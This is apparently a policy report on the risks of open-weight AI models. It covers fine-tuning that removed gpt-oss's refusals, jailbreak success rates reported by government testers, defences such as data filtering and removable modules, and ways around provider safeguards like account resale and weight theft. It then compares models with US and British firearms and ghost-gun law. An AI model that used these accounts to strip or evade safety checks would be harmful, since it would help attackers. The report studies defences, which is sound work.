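Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with OpenAI's own training tools and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed the attacker could do a great deal of further training but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. It then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and did as well as before on a general science test. Next, they made the model as capable as they could in biology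 and cybersecurity.

The biology version could use a web browser and was trained on data that a novice would have struggled to assemble. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. The cybersecurity version did worse than o3. OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model fell short of this threshold. The company went ahead with the release.

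The refusals had failed completely in this test. OpenAI thought the release acceptable because the model without them was still not capable enough to be very dangerous, and because other open-weight models were nearly as good. That reasoning does not support releasing a stronger model with the same safeguards. It also depends on what else is available. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same treatment, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. This would have made gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did.

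Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own product by its own standard, with no outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Still, OpenAI asked the right question for an open release. It is not enough for a developer to measure how often the published version refuses, because an attacker has no reason to use that version.

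Government testers have concentrated on models as released. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 had a more mixed record. It refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it with an obviously malicious purpose, such as planning an attack or evading security software, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required it to develop working attacks from known software flaws and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

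CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from a downloaded copy on its own servers, whereas the closed American models had their classifiers switched on. The comparison accurately describes what a local user and a Claude customer each encounter, but it is hardly a fair judgement of how well Zhipu trains its models. CAISI also calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it used only prompts and did not test versions with the refusals removed.

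Kimi K3's safeguards would hardly have needed removing, since UK AISI and CAISI found that they did not stop the model from attempting any of the offensive work in the cyber tests. The two bodies published this on 23 July, when K3 was still available only as a service. They do not specify how they accessed the model, but if they used Moonshot's own service, the company's system-level safeguards did not intervene either. Running a model as a service allows screening of requests but does not guarantee that the operator will do it.

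### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would resist tampering better if it had never learned the dangerous material. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for others, first removed documents that might teach skills relevant to biological weapons.

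The filter worked in up to two stages. First, a simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

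The team measured the effect with harmless biology questions that indicate whether a model has knowledge useful for weapons. Multiple-choice tests can mislead, because a model that always chose the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

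The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Earlier methods, which tried to suppress knowledge after a model had learned it, had failed within a few hundred steps. One of them failed even when the team trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

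This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive in open weights, but the attack was cheap. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $70 at the $2 an hour per chip that one cloud company charges for a slightly older type. OpenAI's imagined attacker had more than ten thousand times as much to spend. The models were also small, and the team did not train them to hold conversations or carry out tasks, so the results concern factual knowledge rather than practical help with a weapon.

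Filtering also failed to stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When given a relevant scientific summary, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find such text with a search tool may not gain much from the model. That is less reassuring when the hard part is understanding the text rather than finding it.

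They also tried teaching models false biology, which they expected to strengthen the protection. It did not, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, for which it roughly halved the amount of training text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. They found that gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, which suggests that the reduction had little effect. The two studies are compatible if a model can learn a subject from half the text about it. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filter matter, and that developers publish too little about their filters to allow a proper comparison.

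The review also suggests that filtering can address only some harms. It seems to work for whole scientific fields, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons. It does much less to make a model polite or get it to refuse requests, and it may not work for very narrow topics. Hacking is a difficult case because finding a flaw to repair it requires much the same knowledge as finding one to break in. A model without that knowledge would be poor at programming and worse at defending systems, so few developers would want to publish one.

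#### Removable modules

Filtering also has a commercial drawback. It produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that wanted to sell a model's virology abilities only to approved laboratories would have to train two models. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. It has worked with AE Studio, a software and research company, on a method for getting several versions of a model from one training run.

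The method, GRAM, adds small blocks of weights, called modules, to an ordinary model and assigns each one a subject. The virology module always learns from training data about virology, while the main part of the model learns from it only some of the time. As a result, the virology knowledge collects largely in its own module. The developer can then switch that module off for some customers, or delete it before publishing the weights.

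Roland and colleagues measured how much this removed by comparing the model with an ordinary one at different points in its training. A score of 0.6 means it performed as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a first experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one topic it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered models 0.65. Scores on removed topics are far from zero because much of what a model learns about any topic is general language.

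The team then trained models with 800 million weights on web text, computer code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an unusual programming language. GRAM again came close to filtering, and it produced all five versions in one training run rather than five. It did better than filtering when the team labelled only half of the training data by subject, scoring 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lose, compared with 0.85 for the filtered models. This could matter a great deal in practice, because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. A filter lets unlabelled virology into the whole model, while GRAM seems to put most of it in the virology module.

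The gap between what a model kept and what it lost widened as the team increased the size from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Even the largest had less than 1/500 as many weights as K3. Roland and colleagues don't know how refusal training and other later stages would affect the separation. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether anybody could do harm with them. To test whether an attacker could restore a missing subject, they used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect more data to bring back part of the lost ability, as it would in a filtered model.

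If the method works on large models, a company could keep a complete model for approved customers and publish a copy without the dangerous modules. Deleting a module protects better than training the model to refuse, because a downloader can't switch on a module that isn't in the file. But deletion doesn't solve the problem of hacking, because no module can separate knowledge that attackers and defenders both need.

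### Where providers' safeguards fail

The classifier that replaced Fable 5's broken safeguard blocked a known jailbreak, but someone could still find another. Providers that let customers fine-tune closed models online have a further weakness, because researchers have removed safeguards through such services too, as Casper and colleagues note. A provider that makes its classifiers stricter will also turn away more biologists and security engineers, as Anthropic did until August.

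Identity checks fail when someone other than the verified customer uses the account. In spring 2026 a group on the chat platform Discord reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, by combining a contractor's access with a guess at the model's web address. People also resell accounts. Some of the attackers behind the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 used illicitly resold access to commercial models, while others used cheap open-weight ones. The provider can close a resold account when it notices the misuse, but the user may buy another.

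Theft of the weights would be more serious. A thief who copied Fable 5.2 would also have Mythos 5.2, because they are the same model and the classifiers would stay on Anthropic's computers. A stolen closed model might even be more dangerous than an equally capable published one, since its developer would have had less reason to filter the training data. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of Astra and similar models and isolates the systems where it develops them, according to its safety overview.

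Competitors can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights, by training their own model on its answers. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale and said that many of them publish the resulting weights. Anthropic cannot run its classifiers on those copies or ban their users. It also has a commercial interest in the issue, since the copies compete with its products.

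All these failures weaken the case for treating closed models as safe, but the provider can still act after most of them. Anthropic had a new classifier running within weeks of the order against Fable 5. If someone had found an equivalent weakness in an open-weight model, Moonshot or Meta could have released an improved version, but anyone who wanted the weak one would have kept it.

System-level safeguards also burden people who mean no harm. A doctor or lawyer may not be able to accept 30 days of data retention, and a security engineer whose requests keep triggering a classifier may do better with a local model. Local users keep some protections that serve them directly. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. That resistance is in the weights, and an honest user has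 good reason to keep it.

### What licence terms add

Some developers forbid harmful uses in the licence. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model it released in 2024, list prohibited uses. Meta's licence did not prevent people from making "badLlama", a version of Llama with all the safeguards stripped out, though Nobel and colleagues think it plausibly broke the licence. Meta's terms also prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used Llama anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce.

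To enforce a licence, the developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them. It rarely learns of a breach when the model runs on a private computer. Even if it does, damages may be small, because the developer has usually lost nothing. Moonshot's main conditions on K3, the revenue limit and the display of its name, are easier to enforce because they apply to businesses that operate openly, but they protect the company's income and reputation rather than the public.

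Licence terms have some effect on parties with something to lose, though they would not deter someone already planning a crime. A bank's lawyers will read them, and a model host can cite them when it takes down an altered copy. In a case under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a licence that forbids removing safeguards might also help the developer argue that it had not consented to the modification.

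### Which models it matters for

Escaping a provider's safeguards matters most when the model can do something the provider would have prevented, so it matters little for a small model that summarises documents or helps with spelling. Anthropic regards open weights as a potentially higher risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but it calls models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

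Some serious harms, though, require very little ability from a model. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues. These models can run on home computers. The comparable risks from language models are fraud, harassment and encouragement of self-harm, for which a small model with its refusals removed may be capable enough. Filtering whole scientific fields out of the training data would not reduce these risks.

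K3 can sometimes break through a weakly defended simulated network. Its refusals did not prevent this, so an attacker would gain little by removing them. The advantage of running K3 privately is that no operator sees the requests, keeps a record of them or closes the account. A company that rents out the chips will usually know who is paying but not what they ask the model.

The risk would be greater with an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI relies on refusals, restricted access and continuous monitoring to prevent misuse. A developer that published the weights of such a model would keep only the refusals, which anyone could remove, and the effects of any filtering of the training data. Filtering has less evidence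 behind it in hacking than in any other field.

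## How firearms manufacture is licensed, and what happens to guns made at home

American law has for decades regulated guns, a dangerous good that people can either buy from a company or make themselves. The main federal statute, the Gun Control Act of 1968, puts most of its duties on businesses. Congress passed it soon after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, having found that criminals could too easily get untraceable guns, often by post. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court explained that the act's background checks are meant to keep guns away from criminals, while its licences, sales records and serial numbers help the police trace guns.

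### From the factory to the crime scene

Anyone "engaged in the business" of making, importing or dealing in guns needs a licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). A manufacturer is in business if it makes guns as a regular trade, mainly to earn a living and a profit by selling them. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* says a dealer is in business if they intend to buy and sell guns repeatedly, predominantly for profit. A collector who occasionally sells a rifle does not need a licence.

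That leaves many cases unclear, and in 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule listing conduct that would normally count as dealing. ATF moved to repeal the rule in 2026, and a federal court has since permanently vacated it, according to News2A's *District Court Permanently Vacates ATF's Biden-Era 'Engaged in the Business' Rule*. Dealing without a licence is still a crime because the statute itself prohibits it.

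A manufacturer's licence costs $150 for three years. ATF checks the applicant's background and premises, and may inspect a licensee's records once a year without a warrant. It does not test whether the guns are safe. Congress also barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating guns, so an American company can sell a new pistol without any federal body approving the design.

The manufacturer must then put a serial number on each gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. Under the act, this part is itself a firearm, so a shop that sells a bare frame has the same duties as one that sells a complete pistol.

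Each licensed business records every gun it acquires or passes on. A retail buyer also fills in a federal form, giving their identity and declaring that no law bars them from owning a gun. These papers stay with the dealer while it is in business, because Congress has forbidden ATF to build a central register of gun owners. Dealers must currently keep them indefinitely. ATF has proposed a limit of 20 or 30 years, according to the law-firm summary *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*.

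Before handing over the gun, the dealer submits the buyer's details to a national system, which searches for felony convictions and other legal bars. If no answer arrives within three business days, the dealer may usually complete the sale. Federal law does not require private sellers to run a check, though some states do. Someone who buys a gun online normally collects it from a local dealer, who runs the check. Miller (2026), in *Guns could be shipped directly to homes under major rule change*, reports a Trump administration proposal to allow delivery to the buyer's home. Mail-order sales were one of the problems that prompted the 1968 act.

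If police later recover the gun at a crime scene, they send its markings to ATF's National Tracing Center. Staff there contact the manufacturer or importer and follow the sales records to the last known retail buyer, often within hours. This description comes from an ATF fact sheet quoted in *What People Need to Understand About ATF's New Tracing Factsheet* (Knighton, 2026), an article on a gun-rights website. Knighton stresses the word "known", since the records may not include later owners, and complains that only one of ATF's four examples led to an arrest. This is a fair objection to treating a trace as the solution to a crime, but traces also help investigators find a likely source of supply when many crime guns lead back to the same shop or buyer.

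### The exception for home-made guns

The licensing duty applies to businesses. Under federal law, anyone who may lawfully own guns can make one at home for personal use without a licence, a serial number or a background check, and need not tell ATF. A person with a felony conviction would generally commit a crime by possessing a homemade gun, but no dealer runs a check that would reveal the conviction.

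The exception does not cover people who make guns to sell, who need a licence. A workshop also needs one if it lets customers finish frames on its machines, because ATF decided in 2015 that such a business is itself manufacturing guns.

Hobbyists also may not make machine guns. Congress banned civilian ownership of new machine guns in 1986, and the ban covers small devices that make an ordinary pistol fire automatically. Police recoveries of these devices rose 784% between 2019 and 2023, according to ATF. A Texas case, *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026), challenges the ban. In November, the judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted nine to eight against sending the case straight to the full court.

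Another statute prohibits guns that a metal detector would miss, including all-plastic pistols. A 1934 act required makers of short-barrelled rifles and silencers to get ATF's approval first. A court loosened the restrictions on these items in 2026, and CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* reports that the president told the Justice Department not to appeal.

### How kits strained the exception

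In 1968 few people could use the exception, because the machinery, materials and designs needed to make a reliable gun cost too much for an individual. Cheap 3D printers and strong plastics changed that. Companies also began selling kits containing the parts of a gun, with a frame that the buyer had to finish. Some sellers maintained that the law did not count an unfinished frame as a frame or a box of parts as a firearm, and that they could therefore sell the kits to anyone without a licence, a background check, a record or a serial number.

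In an ATF test, a person who had never seen Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit turned it into a working semi-automatic pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. Polymer80 also sold an unfinished frame on its own. To finish it, a buyer mainly had to remove some plastic tabs and drill a few holes.

In 2022 ATF issued a rule that applied the 1968 act to kits and unfinished frames that a buyer could "readily" turn into a working gun or frame. ATF judges this by the time, skill and equipment needed and how easy the missing parts are to get, among other factors. Raw material, such as a plain block of metal, is exempt until it is clearly identifiable as an unfinished part of a weapon. Companies that sell kits covered by the rule need licences and must put serial numbers on the parts, keep records and run background checks on buyers.

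The rule changed little for hobbyists. A person can still make a gun from raw materials, or buy a serial-numbered kit after passing a background check and finish it at home. But if a licensed dealer later takes an unnumbered homemade gun into stock, the dealer must mark it with a serial number, according to ATF.

#### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Gun makers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect. They argued that the 1968 act could never apply to a kit or an unfinished frame, however close to completion. A trial judge in Texas and the Fifth Circuit largely agreed. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two.

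The act defines a firearm as a weapon that fires, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by means of an explosive, or as the frame or receiver of such a weapon. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with the word "weapon". He reasoned that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one if its purpose is obvious. A writer may call a draft a novel, and a shopper may call an unassembled IKEA kit a table. The Polymer80 kit counted as a weapon in the same way, because it had all the necessary parts and its purpose was unmistakable.

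Gorsuch also pointed to starter guns, which normally fire blanks at sporting events. The act expressly covers them, although they must be converted before they can fire bullets. An untrained person can do this in less than an hour with everyday tools. Gorsuch reasoned that if this counts as ready conversion, so does turning a kit into a gun in 21 minutes.

The argument about frames was harder for the government because the part of the definition covering them does not mention ready conversion. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, inferred that Congress meant only finished frames. Gorsuch answered that the act elsewhere requires a serial number on the "frame or receiver" of some incomplete weapons. ATF had also regulated certain unfinished frames for decades, and the challengers admitted that they did not object to its earlier practice.

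The court did not decide how incomplete a kit must be before it no longer counts as a weapon. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The court did not need to set a limit because the challengers had argued that the act covered no kits at all, and a single clear example was enough to defeat that argument. The court also did not decide whether the rule was constitutional.

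#### The rule since the ruling

The challengers took the constitutional question back to the same trial judge, Reed O'Connor, who ruled for them on 17 August 2026. Reuters' *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) gives his two grounds. One is that the rule infringed the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms by restricting access to the parts people need to make their own guns. He pointed out that making guns at home was common in early America.

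His other ground was vagueness. The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional* explains that ATF listed eight factors for deciding what is "readily" convertible, said that others might matter, and set no threshold for any of them. O'Connor called the result "guesswork and intuition".

The vagueness argument seems strong for a half-finished product but weak for a kit like Polymer80's, which the Supreme Court easily classified. One reply to the historical argument is that a right to make a gun need not include a right to buy a nearly finished one anonymously. Everytown Law, a gun-control group, made much the same point when it called the decision "egregiously wrong".

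O'Connor's order protects only Defense Distributed, a company that sells such products, and, for some of those products, members of the Second Amendment Foundation. It did not strike the rule down nationwide. Four days later, a federal appeals court threw out a challenge from the opposite side, brought by California and the gun-control group Giffords (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge*).

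The Trump administration, which defended the rule in court, may still change it. In April 2026 the gun-rights site AmmoLand published *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place*, and then *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming*. In May ATF said only that it was continuing its legal review of the more technically difficult rules and would publish a proposal if changes were needed.

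### What the tracing figures show

American police submitted about 1,600 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Justice Department reports 27,490 for 2023 and a total of 92,702 from 2017 to 2023, and links these guns to nearly 1,700 homicides. The government told the Supreme Court that attempts to trace their owners had been "almost entirely futile".

ATF attributes the increase both to more people making such guns and to police learning to recognise and report them, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Police also traced more guns overall. Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches and Silencers* gives 337,903 trace requests in 2017 and 515,121 in 2023. Suspected home-made guns still rose from about 0.5% of requests to a little over 5%, an increase that better reporting alone is unlikely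 to explain.

Weingarten (2025) calculates in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* that home-made guns were involved in only 1.5% of gun homicides from 2017 to 2023. Most crime guns come from licensed factories. But a 9-millimetre pistol from Polymer80, a kit company, was the ninth most frequently recovered gun of 2022 and 2023, with 21,122 examples.

The figures also give an early indication of what happened after the rule took effect in August 2022. ATF counted 54,722 home-made guns in 2022 and 2023 together, and subtracting the 2023 count leaves 27,232 for 2022. The annual number rose by roughly 40% from 2021 to 2022 and by only 1% the year after.

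The rule may have caused this levelling off by making kits harder to buy, but total trace requests also fell slightly in 2023, several states had introduced their own bans, and cities were suing kit makers. Guns made from older kits were still in circulation, which would hide some of the rule's effect. Few rigorous studies separate these causes, for either the state bans or the federal rule. State bans are particularly hard to evaluate because buyers can bring kits or finished guns from neighbouring states.

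### State laws and 3D printers

More than a dozen states restrict home-made guns more tightly than federal law does. California kept home manufacture legal, but since 2018 residents have had to apply to the state for a serial number before making a gun, pass a background check and then mark the gun with the number. Hobbyists must therefore do much of what a factory and a dealer would otherwise do.

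Delaware went further, banning home manufacture and the possession of guns without serial numbers. A federal judge struck down those bans in September 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Federal Judge Nixes Delaware's Ban on Possessing 'Ghost Guns'*). Virginia tightened its rules that year. Newsroom America, which collects official announcements, lists a new Virginia law on ghost guns in June and a package of ten California gun laws in September that covered 3D-printed firearms, among other subjects.

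A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design. Home gun makers use it mainly to make the frame, the one part that would otherwise require a background check. The other parts are easier to get, because ATF accepts that the 1968 act does not let it regulate barrels, triggers or magazines sold separately. The kit rule has little effect on someone who prints a frame from ordinary plastic, since there is no seller of an unfinished frame to regulate.

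States regulate different stages of making a gun at home. California requires anyone who prints a gun or its frame to have a manufacturer's licence, and restricts the sale of computer-controlled milling machines designed mainly for making guns. New Jersey restricts the design files. Defense Distributed lost a free-speech challenge to that law in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026).

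Other proposals would regulate the printer itself. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring printer manufacturers to build in technology that blocks the printing of gun parts, and legislators in Washington state introduced a similar bill. This would reach people who never deal with a gun company. But it would be hard for software to recognize a gun part from the instructions that move the printer's nozzle. A determined user could alter the part's shape, print it in pieces or replace the printer's software. A cautious filter would also sometimes refuse a harmless bracket or pipe fitting. The requirement would probably stop casual attempts more often than skilled ones.

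### Great Britain licenses the owner

In Great Britain, the Firearms Act 1968 requires a police certificate to possess almost any working gun. An applicant for a rifle must show a good reason for having it, such as target shooting or deer stalking, and the police must be satisfied that the applicant is no danger to the public. The certificate lasts five years and lists each gun. Parliament banned almost all handguns in 1997, after a man shot dead sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane. Businesses that make or sell guns must also register with the police.

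The law makes no general exception for guns made at home. The maker commits an offence by possessing the gun without a certificate, and making a prohibited weapon, such as a handgun, is an offence in itself. Anyone who makes one to sell or pass on can face life imprisonment. These rules apply however the gun is made, so Parliament did not need a separate ban on printing guns. In 2019 a London court convicted a student of making a gun with a 3D printer, in what the police believed was the first such case in the country.

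British law also controls more of a gun's parts. Barrels, frames and bolts each count as firearms for most purposes, so someone who prints a frame cannot simply order the rest. The police can act as soon as they find the gun, even if they cannot discover who made it. In most American states, an officer who finds an unnumbered pistol in someone's home must also establish something else, such as a previous conviction or an intention to sell.

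This system depends on Parliament being free to decide that most people do not need a gun. Congress and the American states cannot decide that, because the Second Amendment protects an individual right to own one.

### The gun makers' shield

American gun makers also have unusual protection from lawsuits. In the late 1990s cities began suing them over the costs of gun violence, and in 2005 Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It bars most civil claims against licensed manufacturers and dealers, and their trade associations, for harm caused by someone else's unlawful misuse of a gun.

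The act has six exceptions. One lets a claimant sue over a defect that causes injury when someone uses the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, so an owner injured when a dropped pistol fires can sue its maker. But if someone deliberately fires a gun while committing a crime, the act treats the shooter's conduct as the only legal cause of the injury, and the victim cannot sue over the design under this exception. A dealer may also be liable for supplying a gun to a buyer the dealer should know is likely to misuse it.

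The most contested exception covers companies that cause the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting used it against Remington, whose rifle the killer carried. They argued that the company's advertising broke Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's highest court let that claim proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

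Mexico relied on the same exception when it sued American manufacturers, accusing them of helping dealers supply Mexican drug cartels. It alleged that the companies knew some dealers were selling guns illegally and did too little to stop them. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that the alleged conduct did not amount to aiding the illegal sales.

The protection for manufacturers depends on the federal licence, so a company that sells kits without a licence, on the theory that they are not firearms, cannot claim the protection. Los Angeles sued Polymer80 over its kits, and in 2023 the company and its founders agreed to pay $5 million and stop selling unnumbered kits in California. Hobbyists have no licence either, so a person injured by a home-made gun can sue its maker for negligence under ordinary state law if the maker can be identified.

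## How far the comparison between guns and model weights holds

Writers on both sides of the argument over open-weight models compare them with guns. Like a gun, a downloaded model works without its maker's help, and its owner can alter it at home. The comparison is useful for thinking about the businesses that make and distribute the product, but much less useful for thinking about what happens after distribution, mainly because people can copy a model without anyone having to manufacture another one.

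### Matching the parts

A gun manufacturer and a model developer both do the part of the work that few others can do, and both choose the design. A government can find them easily and knows whom to hold responsible. However, a licence copied from American gun law would add less than one might expect. ATF does not test the guns, so an equivalent licence would show who had trained a model but not what the model could do.

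For model weights, the equivalent of a serial number would be a fingerprint, such as a short code calculated from the weights or a recognisable pattern in the model's answers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to models, recommends tracking where a model came from (provenance tracking) as one of several safeguards. A fingerprint could help a model host recognise a banned model under a new name. But every copy of Kimi K3 has the same weights and so the same fingerprint. The fingerprint would therefore work like the make of a gun, which does not identify the individual weapon as a serial number does. Investigators would also need something to examine, and a fraudulent email does not contain the weights that produced it. A developer could change a few weights in each download to tell copies apart, but the mark would have to survive quantisation and fine-tuning.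 Even then it would lead only to the first downloader, much as a gun trace leads to the first retail buyer.

Gun dealers and model hosts both distribute makers' products to many users, and both can refuse to supply a product. A dealer who refuses to sell a pistol keeps that pistol from the buyer, but a host that deletes a model stops only downloads from its own site.

Commercial providers' identity checks, like background checks on gun buyers, aim to stop dangerous people from getting the product. The American gun check looks for legal bars to owning a gun, but nobody keeps a list of people who may not use AI. Anthropic admits organisations to Mythos for particular kinds of work, which is closer to the British rule that a rifle owner must show a good reason. A host of open weights could make similar checks before a download, but one approved person could pass the file to everyone else. Someone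 with a clean record can also buy a gun for someone without one, but has to return to the dealer for each gun.

A downloadable base model resembles a gun kit, because a company has done the difficult part and the buyer can finish the job with modest tools. A base model has been through the main stage of training, on a huge amount of text, but not the later stages that teach it to hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. The technology chief of Arcee AI, an American start-up, told Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, that 64 data-centre chips were enough when the company mainly fine-tuned existing models. To train a large model of its own, it needed 2,048 newer ones. *K2-Horizon* is closer to a kit with the factory's plans, because its developers also released 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate versions and the code for each stage. The comparison is weaker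 for most downloadable models, which already work before anyone fine-tunes them, whereas an unfinished pistol frame can't fire.

The home gunsmith and the home fine-tuner both work in private, with no seller to ask what they intend. Someone who removes a model's refusals to write a crime novel takes the same steps as someone planning a crime. Federal law lets hobbyists make guns without a licence but requires one from people who make guns to sell. A similar rule for models would have to distinguish private use from uploading. Fine-tuning a model for private use changes one copy, but someone who uploads the result can supply as many people as a factory does, without charging them. The gun licence would not cover that person, because it depends on an intention to make a profit.

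### What changes when the product is a file

Each home-made gun takes time, tools and materials to make. A model has to be released only once, and then anyone with storage and an internet connection can copy it. The model Muse Glimmer fits on a memory stick. Police who confiscate a gun reduce the number in circulation, but confiscating a laptop leaves every other copy of its model working.

The period before release matters more for open-weight models than any stage of a sale does for guns, because regulators can intervene each time a gun is sold but only once for each model. However, a test before release covers every copy of the model.

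People can also use copies to make better models. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, the American developer of Inkling, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early training data. In *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models*, Farahany's (2025) main objection to treating weights like nuclear material is that uranium, unlike a model, does not improve when people copy it.

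Guns have lawful uses, such as hunting and sport, but these depend on the same ability to fire a projectile that makes guns dangerous. Most uses of language models have nothing to do with weapons. According to Fortune, the software company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its programming assistant, and the delivery company DoorDash uses another for "lower-level work". *AI's Never Just One Thing*, an analysis on Hugging Face, notes that some of the site's most popular downloads are older models that would now cost at most a few thousand dollars to train. In *VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court could call a box of parts a weapon because its purpose was unmistakable, but that reasoning does not work for K3.

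Even in hacking, the same ability can serve attackers and defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a report by researchers who, in October 2026, used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal could use those attacks, but a browser maker could run the same test to decide which fixes are most urgent.

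Borders also do less to stop the spread of model weights than of guns. Customs checks help Britain enforce its handgun ban because smugglers have to get pistols past them, but people in London can download a model as soon as it is published in Beijing.

### What it costs to train a model from nothing

Hobbyists can train a language model from scratch if they accept modest performance. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), reported beating the benchmark score of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, after three hours of training on eight rented chips. This cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for OpenAI's original run.

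Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University got further with graphics cards made for gaming PCs. In *Puro-2B* (2026), they trained a model with two billion weights in under 18 days, using 24 cards at first and 96 later. Their best version cost about $6,900 and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024. That price covers computing for the training run, but not the researchers' time or earlier experiments. An investment firm provided the cards. Costs rise quickly with model size. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports about $35,000 for a research model with 6.9 billion weights, and *EngGPT2* (2026) about €500,000 for a general-use model.

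Arcee's spending is a better guide to the cost of competing with established developers. The company spent $20 million, including salaries and data, on four models in six months. The Decoder reports that this was about half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised. The largest model has 400 billion weights, and its main training run used 2,048 chips for 33 days.

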